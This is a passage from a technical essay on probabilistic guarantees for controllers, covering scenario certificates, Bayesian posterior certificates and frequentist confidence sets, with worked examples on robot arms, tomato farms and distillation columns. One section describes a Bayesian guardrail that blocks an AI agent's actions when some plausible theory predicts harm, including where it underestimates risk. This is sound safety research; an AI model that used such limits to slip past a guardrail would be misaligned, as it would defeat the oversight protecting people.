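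for any two values of the parameter. Let $P$ be uniform on $[0, 1]$, and suppose that the violation at some point $\theta_0$ has size $v > 0$. Moving away from $\theta_0$ can reduce $f$ by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so $f$ stays positive at every point closer than $v/L$. Even if $\theta_0$ is at one end of the range, these points fill an interval of length $v/L$ inside $[0, 1]$ (or the whole range, if $v/L$ exceeds 1). All of them belong to the violation set, so $V \ge v/L$. If the certificate is true and $V \le \varepsilon < 1$, it follows that

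$$v \le L\varepsilon .$$

The specification may still fail at $\theta^*$, but only by a limited amount. Suppose a robot arm must not vibrate by more than 1 mm, and its vibration changes by at most 20 mm per unit of $\theta$. A certificate with $\varepsilon = 1\%$ then guarantees that the vibration is at most 1.2 mm for every $\theta$ between 0 and 1, including this arm's $\theta^*$. The guarantee has confidence $1-\beta$ because the draws may have been unlucky. It does not rely on a fleet or on anyone's opinion about where $\theta^*$ lies.

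Finding $L$ is the hard part. If a resonance lifts the vibration from 1 mm to 5 mm at the centre of a band 0.001 wide, the slope is at least 8,000 mm per unit, and the same certificate allows an excess of 80 mm. An engineer who estimated the slope from the scenarios would probably miss a slope this steep, because about half of tests with 688 draws have no scenario in the band. $L$ has to come from the physics of the arm or an analysis of its equations.

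The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of parameters grows. With $d$ parameters, each between 0 and 1, let $L$ limit the change in $f$ relative to the largest change in any single parameter. A violation of size $v$ at a corner then forces violations throughout a small cube with sides of length $v/L$, whose volume is $(v/L)^d$. Points elsewhere have at least as much room around them. So $V \le \varepsilon$ now implies only

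$$v \le L\,\varepsilon^{1/d}.$$

| Number of parameters $d$ | Largest violation if $V \le 1\%$ | $\varepsilon$ needed to limit it to $0.01L$ | Clean draws needed at $\beta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.01L$ | $10^{-2}$ | 688 |
| 2 | $0.10L$ | $10^{-4}$ | about 69,000 |
| 3 | $0.22L$ | $10^{-6}$ | about 6.9 million |
| 10 | $0.63L$ | $10^{-20}$ | about $7 \times 10^{20}$ |

With ten parameters, a violation of $0.63L$ is 63% of the most that $f$ could change across the box. The certificate still holds, as it did for one parameter, but it now barely limits how large the violation can be on a particular machine.

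Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013) prove the general result in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*. It holds for any space with a defined distance, including spaces of disturbance signals. It requires that, for some strictly increasing function $g$, the ball of radius $r$ around every point has probability at least $g(r)$ under $P$. A design with $V \le \varepsilon$ then violates the constraint by at most $L\,g^{-1}(\varepsilon)$ at any point. On the unit interval $g(r) = r$, which gives $L\varepsilon$ again. The analyst therefore has a reason to choose a $P$ that does not neglect any region, since the real system could be there.

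They also bound the cost of the design. If some design meets every constraint with a margin, then with confidence $1-\beta$ the cost of the fully robust optimum exceeds that of the scenario design by at most a constant times $L\,g^{-1}(\varepsilon)$. The constant is 1 for problems that minimise a worst-case cost, like the compensator's variance. *Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach* (2022) derives bounds on the cost from the same two assumptions, a design that meets every constraint with a margin and a limited slope.

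One of the paper's examples shows how loose the bound can be. A design is a point $(x_1, x_2)$ that must satisfy $x_1\cos\theta + x_2\sin\theta \le 1$ for every angle $\theta$, so it must lie within a circle of radius 1. With $P$ uniform over the angles and $V \le 1\%$, the general result limits the violation to $\sqrt{2}\,\pi \times 0.01$, or about 0.044. The exact limit is much smaller. A point at distance $\rho > 1$ from the centre violates the constraint for a share $\arccos(1/\rho)/\pi$ of the angles. If that share is at most 1%, $\rho$ is at most about 1.0005, so the violation is at most about 0.0005, roughly 90 times smaller than the general limit. The gap arises because the constraint function is flat near its peak, while $L$ is set by its steepest part.

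A scenario design will seldom satisfy the constraints at every parameter value, no matter how smooth the problem is. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues give an example in which the only robust optimum is zero and the scenario optimum is the smallest of the $N$ draws. For any $P$ without point masses, the smallest draw is greater than zero with probability one, so the scenario design violates the original constraint. Adding scenarios can shrink the violation but cannot eliminate it.

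For an engineer who knows $L$, a regular grid gives the same bound with fewer tests. In one dimension, 50 evenly spaced tests at 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99 leave every $\theta$ within 0.01 of a test. If the controller passes all of them, the violation is at most $0.01L$ everywhere. Random sampling needs 688 draws to reach the same conclusion. In ten dimensions the grid has $50^{10}$ points, or about $10^{17}$, which is too many to test but still several thousand times fewer than the random draws in the table. Random sampling needs few tests in high dimensions only because the engineer accepts a bound on the volume of the bad set. Bai and colleagues similarly warn that a small bad set does not imply a nearly correct worst case, and that finding the worst case generally takes exponentially many samples.

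### Icicles

Lagoa and Barmish say that with many parameters, the violation set often looks like icicles that hang from the edges of the parameter box and taper towards the middle. The icicles come close to the nominal point but contain very little volume. Classical robustness analysis has to stop at the nearest tip, which is why Lagoa and Barmish consider it so conservative.

Garatti and Campi give an example in ten dimensions. Suppose that every parameter lies between 0 and 1, and that the controller fails when all ten are below one half. The violation set runs from a corner of the box to its centre, yet its volume is $(1/2)^{10}$, which is less than 0.1%. About half the time, 688 uniform draws would all miss it. The controller fails even on an almost nominal system with every parameter at 0.49.

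This is reassuring for a fleet that fills the box evenly, since fewer than one unit in a thousand fails. For one machine, the shape of the violation set matters as much as its volume. If the engineer has reason to think the machine is close to nominal, a thin spike of failures that reaches the centre of the box is more worrying than a thick block of failures in a far corner, but uniform weighting gives the block the larger $V$.

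A worked example by Bai and colleagues has a violation set that is thinner still. They study a system with four uncertain parameters, each between −0.5 and 0.5, whose stability depends on the roots of a polynomial. All 4,603 uniform draws were stable, so with 99% confidence at most 0.1% of the box is unstable. They compare this box with one of half-width 0.01, which contains every fully stable box around the nominal point, and report that accepting a small risk increases the volume by a factor of at least 6.25 million. But when $q_1 = 0.01$, the constant term of the polynomial is zero whatever the other parameters are, so the polynomial has a root at zero and the system is not stable. This slice of the box has no volume, so a uniform draw has zero probability of hitting it. A real system reaches it if $q_1$ rises from its nominal value by 2% of the permitted deviation. The least stable draw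 was a hint of this, with a root whose real part was −0.0000042.

Design methods can also push failures into regions that have low probability under the chosen weighting. Garatti and Campi give an algorithm that deliberately discards scenarios, at each step removing the one whose removal most improves the objective. On a second compensator problem, also with uniform $P$, they drew 5,427 scenarios and discarded 60. The guaranteed output variance fell from 6.00 to 1.42, and the certificate bounded the violation probability at 2.5%. The actual violation set was a triangle in one corner of the parameter square, covering 1.2% of the square's area. Shrinking the square evenly by 2.5% of its area would have lowered the variance only to 5.64.

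This is a large gain for a small loss of volume, and the designer can see exactly which systems exceed the bound. But the designer never judged that triangular corner to be unimportant. The uniform weighting gave it the same weight as any other region of equal area, and the algorithm excluded it because covering it would have raised the variance bound considerably. If the one real plant lies in the triangle, its variance will exceed 1.42 for as long as it runs. An analyst who defends $V$ as a measure of importance should therefore look at where the failures lie and consider whether those systems matter as little as their area suggests.

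### The choice of units

A weighted volume also depends on how the engineer writes the parameter down. Take the controller that fails between 0.500 and 0.501, and let $\theta$ range from 0.001 to 1. If $P$ is uniform in $\theta$, then

$$V = \frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx 0.10\%.$$

If $\theta$ is a friction coefficient whose order of magnitude is unknown, the engineer may prefer to sample uniformly in $\log\theta$. Then

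$$V = \frac{\ln(0.501/0.500)}{\ln(1/0.001)} \approx 0.029\%.$$

The controller, the range and the failing band are the same in both calculations. The difference is much larger for failures at the low end. A controller that fails between 0.001 and 0.002 also has $V \approx 0.10\%$ under the first distribution but $V \approx 10\%$ under the second, so a certificate that $V \le 1\%$ is true only in the units of the first distribution.

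Campi and Calafiore's rule for converting a bound from one distribution to another is of little help here. Near 0.001, the log-uniform density is about 145 times the uniform density, so a 1% bound under the uniform distribution becomes 145% under the log-uniform one, which is useless. Converting in the opposite direction multiplies the bound by about 7.

Physics rarely determines which scale is natural. An engineer can describe a spring by its stiffness or by the reciprocal, its compliance, and a distribution that is uniform in one is not uniform in the other. Barmish and Lagoa's class has the same weakness. If a capacitance lies between 30 and 70 microfarads, its range extends equally far on either side of 50, but the range of its reciprocal extends more than twice as far on one side of 1/50 as on the other. Changing the range also changes $V$, even when the units stay the same.

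The bounds on the size of the violation remain valid under a change of units. An engineer can derive one bound from draws that are uniform in $\theta$ and another from draws that are uniform in $\log\theta$, using the appropriate slope for each. The two will usually differ, but each is an upper limit for every $\theta$, so the engineer can use the smaller one. Two values of $V$ cannot be combined this way because they measure different things.

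### Certificates as benchmarks

Willems offers a way to accept a conventional $P$ without claiming that it describes the plant. He separates the descriptive part of an engineering problem, which makes claims about reality, from the prescriptive part, in which the designer states what counts as good performance. His example is the Kalman filter, a method for estimating a signal from noisy measurements. Textbooks usually derive it by assuming that the signals are random. Willems derives the same formulas by looking for the smallest unknown inputs, in the least-squares sense, that would explain the measurements. This derivation requires the designer to choose a criterion, but not to claim that the signals are random.

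Treating $P$ as a measure of importance moves it from the descriptive part to the prescriptive part in the same way. Willems also warns that reaching the same formulas by two derivations does not justify adding unverified structure to a model. His warning applies here because the scenario theorem gives the same $N$, $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ whether $P$ expresses importance or chance. An engineer who chose $P$ as a convention and then tells a client that the reactor has a 1% chance of failing is making a claim that the theorem does not support.

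Willems suggests an intermediate position, in which engineers regard certificates as "guarantees of good performance under benchmark conditions". The conditions need not be those in which the device will operate, and they may not even be physically possible. For example, an error-correcting code may come with a guarantee that it can restore any message containing no more than a certain percentage of errors. This guarantee is useful even if nobody can predict how many errors a given channel will introduce.

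A scenario certificate can serve as a benchmark for comparing designs if they are all tested under the same $P$, but the ranking can depend on which $P$ is chosen. Suppose $\theta$ again ranges from 0.001 to 1, and one controller fails for $\theta$ between 0.001 and 0.002 and another for $\theta$ between 0.500 and 0.505. With $P$ uniform in $\theta$, the first has the lower violation probability, 0.10% against 0.50%. With $P$ uniform in $\log\theta$, the second has the lower one, 0.14% against 10%. Engineers who want a fair comparison have to agree on the range, the units and the weighting before they see how either controller performs.

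## The probability as a degree of belief about the one system

The operator of the reactor built to order wants to know how likely this reactor is to fail, which a benchmark score does not measure. Bayesians can give such a probability because they use probability to express how strongly someone believes a statement, given what that person knows. The statement can be about something that never varies. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three possible Swiss sites for a nuclear waste repository. One of the criteria was the probability that erosion would expose the repository within the next million years. Someone has to choose a site even though nobody will ever observe how often repositories at one site are exposed.

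Straub and colleagues see no reason to reserve probability for aleatory uncertainty, although some authors would reserve it that way. They justify using it for epistemic uncertainty either by interpreting it as a subjective degree of belief or simply on pragmatic grounds.

This interpretation explains why the figure for the owner with the gauge went from 0.1% to 10% to 100%. The three figures, which as frequencies belonged to different classes of units, are successive beliefs about one unit, each derived from the one before by Bayes' rule. The initial 0.1% also equals the average belief the owner expects to hold after using the gauge. Suppose the gauge sorts units into ranges of width 0.01. Before measuring, the owner sees a 1% chance that the gauge will show the range containing the bad band, which would raise the belief to 10%, and a 99% chance that it will rule the band out, which would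 lower the belief to zero. The average, weighted by these chances, is 0.1%.

A belief about one unit can also guide a decision. Suppose the owner is 10% sure that the unit is bad, that switching on a bad unit costs €1 million, and that fitting a safer controller costs €50,000. Switching the unit on as it is has an expected loss of €100,000, so the owner should fit the safer controller. With a perfect gauge, the owner would fit the controller only if the unit was bad, at an expected cost of €5,000, so the gauge is worth up to €45,000. Straub and colleagues call this figure the information value and use it to rank uncertainties by how much they matter to a decision. The calculation would make no sense if the 10% were a weighting chosen by convention.

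### From measurements to a certificate

*A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, published by Robert Lefringhausen, Annalena Daniels, Michael Fink and Sandra Hirche in November 2026, turns such beliefs into a scenario certificate. The system has a state $x_t$ that nobody observes directly:

$$x_{t+1} = f_\theta(x_t, u_t, v_t), \qquad y_t = g_\theta(x_t, u_t) + w_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the command and $y_t$ is the measured output. The noise $v_t$ affects how the system evolves, while $w_t$ only corrupts the measurement. The engineer knows the form of $f$ and $g$, for instance from physics, but not the parameters $\theta$.

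The engineer first writes down a prior $p(\theta)$ and a similar distribution for the starting state. The real system then supplies data $D$, a record of past commands and outputs. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

For a nonlinear system with hidden states, the posterior generally has no usable formula, because $p(D \mid \theta)$ averages over every path the hidden state could have taken. Some methods replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, but the resulting error is hard to quantify. The four researchers instead sample from the posterior itself using particle Markov chain Monte Carlo.

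In one version, the computer holds a current value $\theta$ and proposes another value, $\theta'$. To find out how well $\theta'$ explains the data, it simulates many copies of the hidden state, called particles, and gives more weight to those that match the measurements. The weights yield an estimate $\hat p(D \mid \theta')$. If proposals are as likely in one direction as in the other, the computer moves to $\theta'$ with probability

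$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\hat p(D \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')}{\hat p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}\right).$$

The algorithm always accepts a candidate that is more probable under the posterior than the current value, and it accepts one that is a quarter as probable a quarter of the time. In the long run, the chain of values visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The engineer discards the early values, which depend on where the chain started. Neighbouring values are similar, so the engineer also keeps values only at regular intervals, or runs a separate chain for each value kept.

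Each sample consists of a parameter value and a possible history of the hidden state. The computer adds random future noise and simulates the controller forward, which gives one possible future of the system. This is a scenario, and $P$ is now the distribution of such futures given the data, known as the posterior predictive distribution. The engineer simulates $N$ scenarios, counts the number $k$ that break the specification, and solves

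$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} = \beta$$

for $\varepsilon$. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard upper limit for a proportion.

Suppose that none of 1,000 scenarios breaks the specification and that $\beta = 0.001$. Only the term with $i = 0$ remains, so $(1-\varepsilon)^{1000} = 0.001$ and

$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.001^{1/1000} \approx 0.69\%.$$

Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States*, had already derived this formula for a run with no violations. With three violations among the 1,000, the bound rises to 1.3%. The arithmetic is the same as for any fixed controller tested on fresh draws, but $P$ now reflects measurements of the real system.

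### What each assumption does

The certificate requires three assumptions. The mildest is that the controller does not depend on the scenarios used to test it. The engineer can easily satisfy this one, because the computer can generate any number of new scenarios from the same data.

The samples must also be independent draws from the posterior. No theorem gives the number of early values an engineer must discard, so this assumption rests on diagnostics. Correlated samples can weaken the bound. If the 1,000 scenarios are 100 different ones, each repeated ten times, a clean run supports a bound of only 6.7%, ten times the figure in the certificate. Lefringhausen, Springer and Hirche (2025), in *Learning Dynamics from Infrequent Output Measurements for Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Control*, warn that clusters of nearly identical scenarios make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

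The third assumption, that the true parameters and starting state are themselves draws from the prior, matters most. The engineer needs it to conclude that the real system will fail with probability at most $\varepsilon$, because that conclusion requires the real system to be one more draw from the same distribution as the scenarios. The inequality $V \le \varepsilon$ does not depend on this assumption, because the test bounds the share of posterior futures in which the controller fails, wherever $\theta^*$ may lie.

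If a grower picks a tomato variety at random from a catalogue and the prior describes the catalogue, then $\theta^*$ is literally a draw from the prior. The posterior probabilities then match frequencies over many such growers, so this case again relies on the population from the frequency reading. The reactor was built to order and not drawn from anything, so the assumption that $\theta^*$ is a draw from the prior can mean only that the prior correctly expresses what the engineer believed before seeing the data. The 0.69% is then a bound on that engineer's belief, and a regulator who starts from a different prior can get a different figure from the same data. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) counts every prior with any spread as misspecified if the true parameter is fixed, which matters for anyone who wants long-run guarantees at that one value.

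### What β covers

As before, $\beta$ covers only the risk of an unlucky set of draws, which now come from the posterior. Extra simulation takes little effort and reduces this risk, but adds no information about the plant. As the number of scenarios grows, the bound approaches $V$, which can still be large if the data are poor.

$\beta$ does not account for any error in the prior. Suppose that a controller fails whenever a friction coefficient exceeds 0.50 and that the true value is 0.52. One engineer trusts the supplier's data sheet and adopts a normal prior with mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.02. A single measurement, with an error of standard deviation 0.05, gives 0.52. The posterior mean is then 0.417, and the posterior probability of failure is about 3.5 in a million. A test on 1,000 posterior scenarios will almost certainly show no failures, and the engineer will issue a certificate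 of 0.69% for a controller that always fails. A colleague with the same measurement and prior mean but a prior standard deviation of 0.2 would put the probability of failure at about 60%.

The first engineer cannot find this mistake by simulating a million scenarios, but more measurements would reveal it. After 100 readings that average 0.52, the first engineer's probability of failure is 99.6% and the colleague's is above 99.99%. The usual defence of priors is that more data would reveal such mistakes, and it is a good defence when data are plentiful. But engineers use the Bayesian method largely because data are scarce, which is when the prior has the most influence.

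A wrong model class is harder to correct than a wrong prior. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate, and describes a misspecified model as somewhat more troublesome. Suppose the friction rises with temperature, but the model treats it as constant and the engineer takes every measurement on cold mornings. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates around the cold-morning value. None of the scenarios will then include the friction of a hot afternoon, but the confidence will still be 99.9%.

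*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) calls its safety property "Bayesian forward invariance", so readers can see from the name that the probability is a degree of belief. More certificates could be named this way.

### Two hundred simulated tomato crops

*A Bayesian Framework* tests its method on a simulated vertical farm, a building where tomatoes grow in stacked layers. Each day the operator sets the temperature, water supply, light and carbon dioxide. Cameras give noisy measurements of the biomass, but two other quantities, which govern development and ageing, are not measured. The farm must deliver 8 kg per square metre on day 100, and the operator accepts a 5% risk of falling short. Six parameters of the crop model are unknown, and their prior comes from published values for two tomato cultivars and five legumes with similar growth.

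In each of 200 runs, the computer drew a "true" crop from the prior, simulated its growth for 75 days and recorded the measurements. It then planned the remaining 25 days using 400 posterior scenarios, with a penalty on the worst 5% of outcomes, and tested the plan on 5,000 new scenarios. If the plan failed the test or passed by too wide a margin, the computer adjusted the penalty and tried again, up to eight times. Each attempt used an eighth of the total $\beta$ of 0.001. At that level, a plan can pass with up to about 195 failures among the 5,000 scenarios, or 3.9%, because the test requires a margin below 5%.

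The study compared this planner with one that did not use the measurements, one that treated its best estimate as the truth, and an "oracle" that had exact information about the crop and all future noise.

| Planner | Runs with a plan | Plans that missed the target | Median cost relative to oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior scenarios | 155 of 200 | 0 of 155 | 1.24 |
| Prior scenarios, no measurements | 0 of 200 | – | – |
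| Single best estimate | 191 of 200 | 119 of 191 | 1.00 |
| Oracle | 192 of 200 | – | 1 |

The best-estimate planner missed the target in 62% of its plans because it left no margin for error. The posterior planner issued no certificate in 45 runs, including the eight in which even the oracle found no feasible plan. An operator could treat a missing certificate as a warning to renegotiate the delivery. In the 155 certified runs, replanning every five days still produced no misses and reduced the median cost from 24% to 14% above the oracle's.

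Taken alone, 155 plans without a miss put the failure rate below 1.9% with 95% confidence. The median certificate's bound was 4.0%, which at this sample size corresponds to failures in about 3% of the posterior scenarios. If those probabilities were accurate, four or five of the plans should have missed the target, and the chance of no misses would be about 1%. The runs may have been lucky, or the posterior may have been wider than necessary, which is an error on the safe side.

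The study checks the sampler, the planner and the statistics, but it cannot check the prior, because every true crop was drawn from it. A grower with an unusual cultivar would want to know what happens when the crop lies far in the tail of a prior built largely on legumes. Lefringhausen and colleagues used the same design in related work on infrequent measurements. They simulated 100 patients with type 1 diabetes, drawn from the prior, and planned each patient's insulin using 100 posterior scenarios. Blood glucose stayed within safe limits in all 100 cases, compared with 56 for a controller that used one nominal model. They gave no formal guarantee in that work.

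### The same true system fifty times

In an earlier study from this line of work, *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues (2025) kept the true system fixed, which is closer to the situation of an engineer who has one machine. They looked for a region of states that the system can never leave once inside. The proof, called a barrier certificate, uses a function $h$ that is positive inside the region and zero on its edge. Along every trajectory inside, $h$ may shrink by only a limited fraction at each step, so it can never become negative.

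The test system was a two-variable model of a nerve cell with three unknown parameters. Only one variable was measurable, and each run used 2,000 noisy readings of it. The computer fitted $h$ on 696 posterior samples and checked it on 232 others, keeping one sample and discarding the next 150 to reduce correlation. If $h$ passed on all 232, the certificate gave a probability of at least 95% that the region was safe, with confidence 99.9%. (The formula for a fixed controller would have asked for only 135 clean draws. The proof uses a more general theorem that costs extra samples.)

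Each of 50 runs generated new data from the same true parameters. The fitting step found a candidate in every run. Of these 50 candidates, 36 passed the check, and all 36 were valid for the true system. When the samples came from the prior instead of the posterior, the fitting step found no candidate in any run.

These runs are reassuring about the sampler, but they are an easy test of the prior. The true parameters were 0.01, −0.005 and 0, and the prior was normal with mean zero and variance 0.1, so each true value was within a few hundredths of a standard deviation of the prior mean. There were also few runs. Even if 8% of certificates were invalid, 36 valid ones in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

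The 36 successes are evidence about how the method behaves at this one value. They do not show that it would do as well if the true value were two standard deviations from the prior mean.

### Beliefs about the disturbances instead

The phrase "Bayesian scenario approach" can also refer to placing a prior on the unknown sampling distribution $P$ rather than on the system, as Garatti and Campi did in *Learning for Control* (2019). Their example has four masses joined by springs. The engineer knows every mass and stiffness exactly, and only the random disturbance is uncertain. The scenarios are 500 recorded disturbances, and the belief is about the distribution that produced them.

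Garatti and Campi introduced the prior to improve on the usual theorem for convex designs, which allows for as many decisive scenarios (those that determine the solution) as there are variables. The springs problem has 75 variables, for which the theorem gives a bound of about 20% at $\beta = 0.001$. After solving it, they found only 11 decisive scenarios. Replacing 75 with 11 in the formula can give a badly wrong bound.

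They prove it with an artificial problem that has two kinds of constraint, a common kind and a rare kind with probability $p$. The solution has a single decisive scenario essentially only if every draw was of the rare kind. In that case the sample contains no common constraints and the design violates nearly all of them, so $V$ is at least $1-p$. Such a sample is extremely unlikely, but anyone who finds a single decisive scenario in this problem almost certainly has such a sample. Without some prior knowledge of the problem, a small number of decisive scenarios therefore guarantees nothing.

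A full prior over all possible distributions would be very hard to specify. Garatti and Campi prove that it is enough to specify something much simpler, the prior probability of each number of decisive scenarios. With a flat prior for the springs problem, 11 decisive scenarios make it very likely that $V$ is below 10%. Changing the prior to favour 11 strongly hardly affected the result.

In this approach, $V$ is still a frequency, the long-run share of disturbances that stretch a spring too far. The engineer has a belief about how large $V$ is. In the farm study, the belief is about the crop itself. A prior on $P$ does not help with a fixed $\theta^*$ unless the engineer also has reason to treat $\theta^*$ as a draw from $P$.

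### Trusting the most pessimistic plausible theory

A posterior probability of failure is an average over the systems that might be the real one, so it can be low even when the real system is very likely to fail. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, address this problem for a guardrail, a program that blocks an AI agent's action if the risk of harm is too high. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. Suppose nine of ten equally credible members see no danger in an action and the tenth is certain it will cause harm. The average probability of harm is 10%, but if the tenth member is right, the true probability is 100%. Acting on the highest probability given by any member would be safe, and Bengio and colleagues refine this by leaving out members whose theories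 the data have made implausible.

They assume a list of theories, finite or countably infinite, that includes the true theory $\tau^*$, and a prior that gives $\tau^*$ a positive probability. In the simpler of their two settings, the observations are independent draws from one distribution and no two theories are identical. The posterior then converges on $\tau^*$, so from some point on $\tau^*$ is more probable than any rival. Let $h(\tau)$ be the probability of harm from a given action under theory $\tau$, and let $\tilde\tau$ be the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm. From that point on,

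$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tau^*).$$

The left inequality holds because $\tau^*$ is the most probable theory, and the right one because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by $P(\tau^* \mid D)$ gives $h(\tau^*) \le h(\tilde\tau)$. The theorem does not give the number of observations this takes, so a user cannot tell whether the bound holds yet.

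The other setting allows dependent data, such as an agent produces when it changes its behaviour as it learns. There the key fact is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the truth never drops below $\delta P(\tau^*)$. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total probability down to and including its own place. Call the kept set $I_\alpha$. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

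$$h(\tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in I_\alpha} h(\tau)$$

at all times and for all actions.

The probability $1-\delta$ concerns the data that the fixed, true theory produces. Unlike the guarantee for the tomato farm, it does not require that the true theory was drawn from the prior. To prove convergence in the simpler setting, Bengio and colleagues start from Joseph Doob's theorem, which does assume such a draw. The theorem's conclusion can fail only for a set of theories with total prior probability zero. On a countable list, a theory with positive prior probability cannot belong to that set, so the conclusion holds for it.

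The argument fails for a continuous parameter, because a continuous prior gives every exact value probability zero, including $\theta^*$. Other theorems prove convergence for smooth models with finitely many parameters. But if the prior excludes the truth, the posterior may never converge. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and a prior split between two biased ones. If the biased coins land heads 60% and 40% of the time, an excess of ten heads over tails makes the observer more than 98% sure that the coin is the 60% one. In more than a third of runs of 100 fair tosses, the observer ends up at least this sure of one of the two wrong theories. If the tosses continue forever, the belief keeps swinging between them.

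Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult in practice because the user has to know roughly how much prior probability the truth received. In the paper's experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. The rewards depended on a hidden vector with 1,024 equally likely values, so $P(\tau^*)$ was 1/1,024. A guarantee with $\delta = 5\%$ therefore requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes, guardrails with $\alpha$ close to zero prevented most explosions, but they rejected almost every action and the agent earned little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing one.

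In practice a computer can only approximate the posterior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds a safety margin proportional to the approximation error and favors withholding an action when the uncertainty is large.

This caution can keep a controller switched off even when it is unlikely to fail. Take the controller that fails only when $\theta$ is between 0.500 and 0.501, and suppose the owner divides the range of $\theta$ into 1,000 equally likely values, one of which lies in the bad band. The average probability of failure is 0.1%, low enough for a 1% certificate. Under the most pessimistic plausible theory, the probability is 100%, and it remains 100% after the crude gauge has narrowed the possibilities to ten values that include the bad one. Under this rule, the owner may not switch the controller on until a measurement has made the bad value implausible.

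## The system as fixed, with only the data random

A guardrail that trusts the most pessimistic plausible theory needs a prior to settle which theories are plausible. A frequentist, who treats $\theta^*$ as fixed and only the data $D$ as random, settles this without one. A second round of measurements on the same machine would bring different noise, so the engineer looks for a rule that turns any data set into a set $C(D)$ of parameter values and satisfies

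$$\mathbb{P}_{\theta}\{\theta \in C(D)\} \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where $\mathbb{P}_\theta$ is the probability over the noise when the true value is $\theta$. Statisticians call $C(D)$ a confidence set and the probability on the left its coverage. Because the inequality holds for every value, it holds for $\theta^*$, whatever $\theta^*$ may be.

With a single reading $y$ and normal noise of standard deviation 1, the interval $y \pm 1.96$ has coverage 95%, because the noise stays within 1.96 of zero 95% of the time. Some rules don't require the engineer to know the distribution of the noise. Suppose $y_i = \theta^* x_i + n_i$, where the inputs $x_i$ are known and the noise terms $n_i$ are independent and symmetric about zero. To test a candidate $\theta$, the engineer computes the residuals $y_i - \theta x_i$ and the absolute value of the sum $\sum x_i (y_i - \theta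 x_i)$. The engineer then flips the signs of the residuals at random and recomputes this absolute value, 19 times over. If the candidate is the true value, the residuals equal the noise terms, and each of the 20 absolute values is equally likely to be the largest. Rejecting a candidate only when its original value is the largest therefore excludes $\theta^*$ exactly one time in 20. This method is called Sign-Perturbed Sums, and *Distribution-Free Confidence Ellipsoids for Ridge Regression with PAC Bounds* (2026) extends a version of it to a wider class of estimates.

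Coverage is a long-run frequency, but it doesn't require a population of similar machines, so it suits the reactor built to order. A laboratory might apply 95% rules to a reactor this month, a pump the next and an aircraft after that. If its assumptions about the noise are right, at least 95% of its sets will contain the true value in the long run, however the true values are distributed.

### From a confidence set to a controller

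Suppose the engineer designs a controller that meets the specification at every $\theta$ in $C(D)$. It can then fail on the real system only if $\theta^*$ lies outside the set, so

$$\mathbb{P}_{\theta^*}\{\text{the engineer issues a controller that fails}\} \le \mathbb{P}_{\theta^*}\{\theta^* \notin C(D)\} \le \delta .$$

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) use this two-step method in *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees*. They argue that it fits robust control, the branch of control engineering that designs for the worst case, because the true system is already assumed to be fixed and to lie in a set of possible systems. Statistics is needed only to find a smaller set. They contrast their guarantee with the scenario approach, where the probability comes from random draws inside the algorithm, and with Bayesian methods,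 which rely on a prior that may be wrong.

Fiedler and colleagues' example is a distillation column with an unknown nonlinear function $\phi$ in its two input channels. At first the engineer knows only that $\phi(x)/x$ lies between −0.9 and 0.9. The best robust controller for that range has a guaranteed performance level of 10.56, where lower is better. They then take 50 noisy measurements of $\phi$, set $\delta$ to 0.1% and obtain a range from −0.25 to 0.55. The true range is −0.06 to 0.36. Designing for the learned range lowers the guaranteed level to 3.16.

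The same method distinguishes two machines that have the same scenario certificate. Suppose the owner of the controller that fails only when $\theta$ is between 0.500 and 0.501 measures $\theta$ with a gauge whose error is normal with standard deviation 0.005. The 95% interval is the reading plus or minus 0.0098, and the owner accepts the controller only if it works throughout that interval. If $\theta^* = 0.6$, the owner practically always accepts, because the interval practically never overlaps the failure range, whereas if $\theta^* = 0.5005$, the two overlap 96% of the time and the owner rejects the controller that often.

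### What the coverage depends on

For an unknown function, the engineer has to assume something about how it behaves between the measurements. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, derive the kind of bound that the distillation example uses. Gaussian process regression fits a curve to noisy points and gives an estimate $\mu(x)$ at each input, along with a measure of uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ that is larger away from the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the noise, the true function $f$ satisfies

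$$|f(x)-\mu(x)| \le \beta_f\,\sigma(x)\ \text{ for all } x, \qquad \beta_f = B + R\sqrt{\ln\det(K+\bar\lambda I) - 2\ln\delta}.$$

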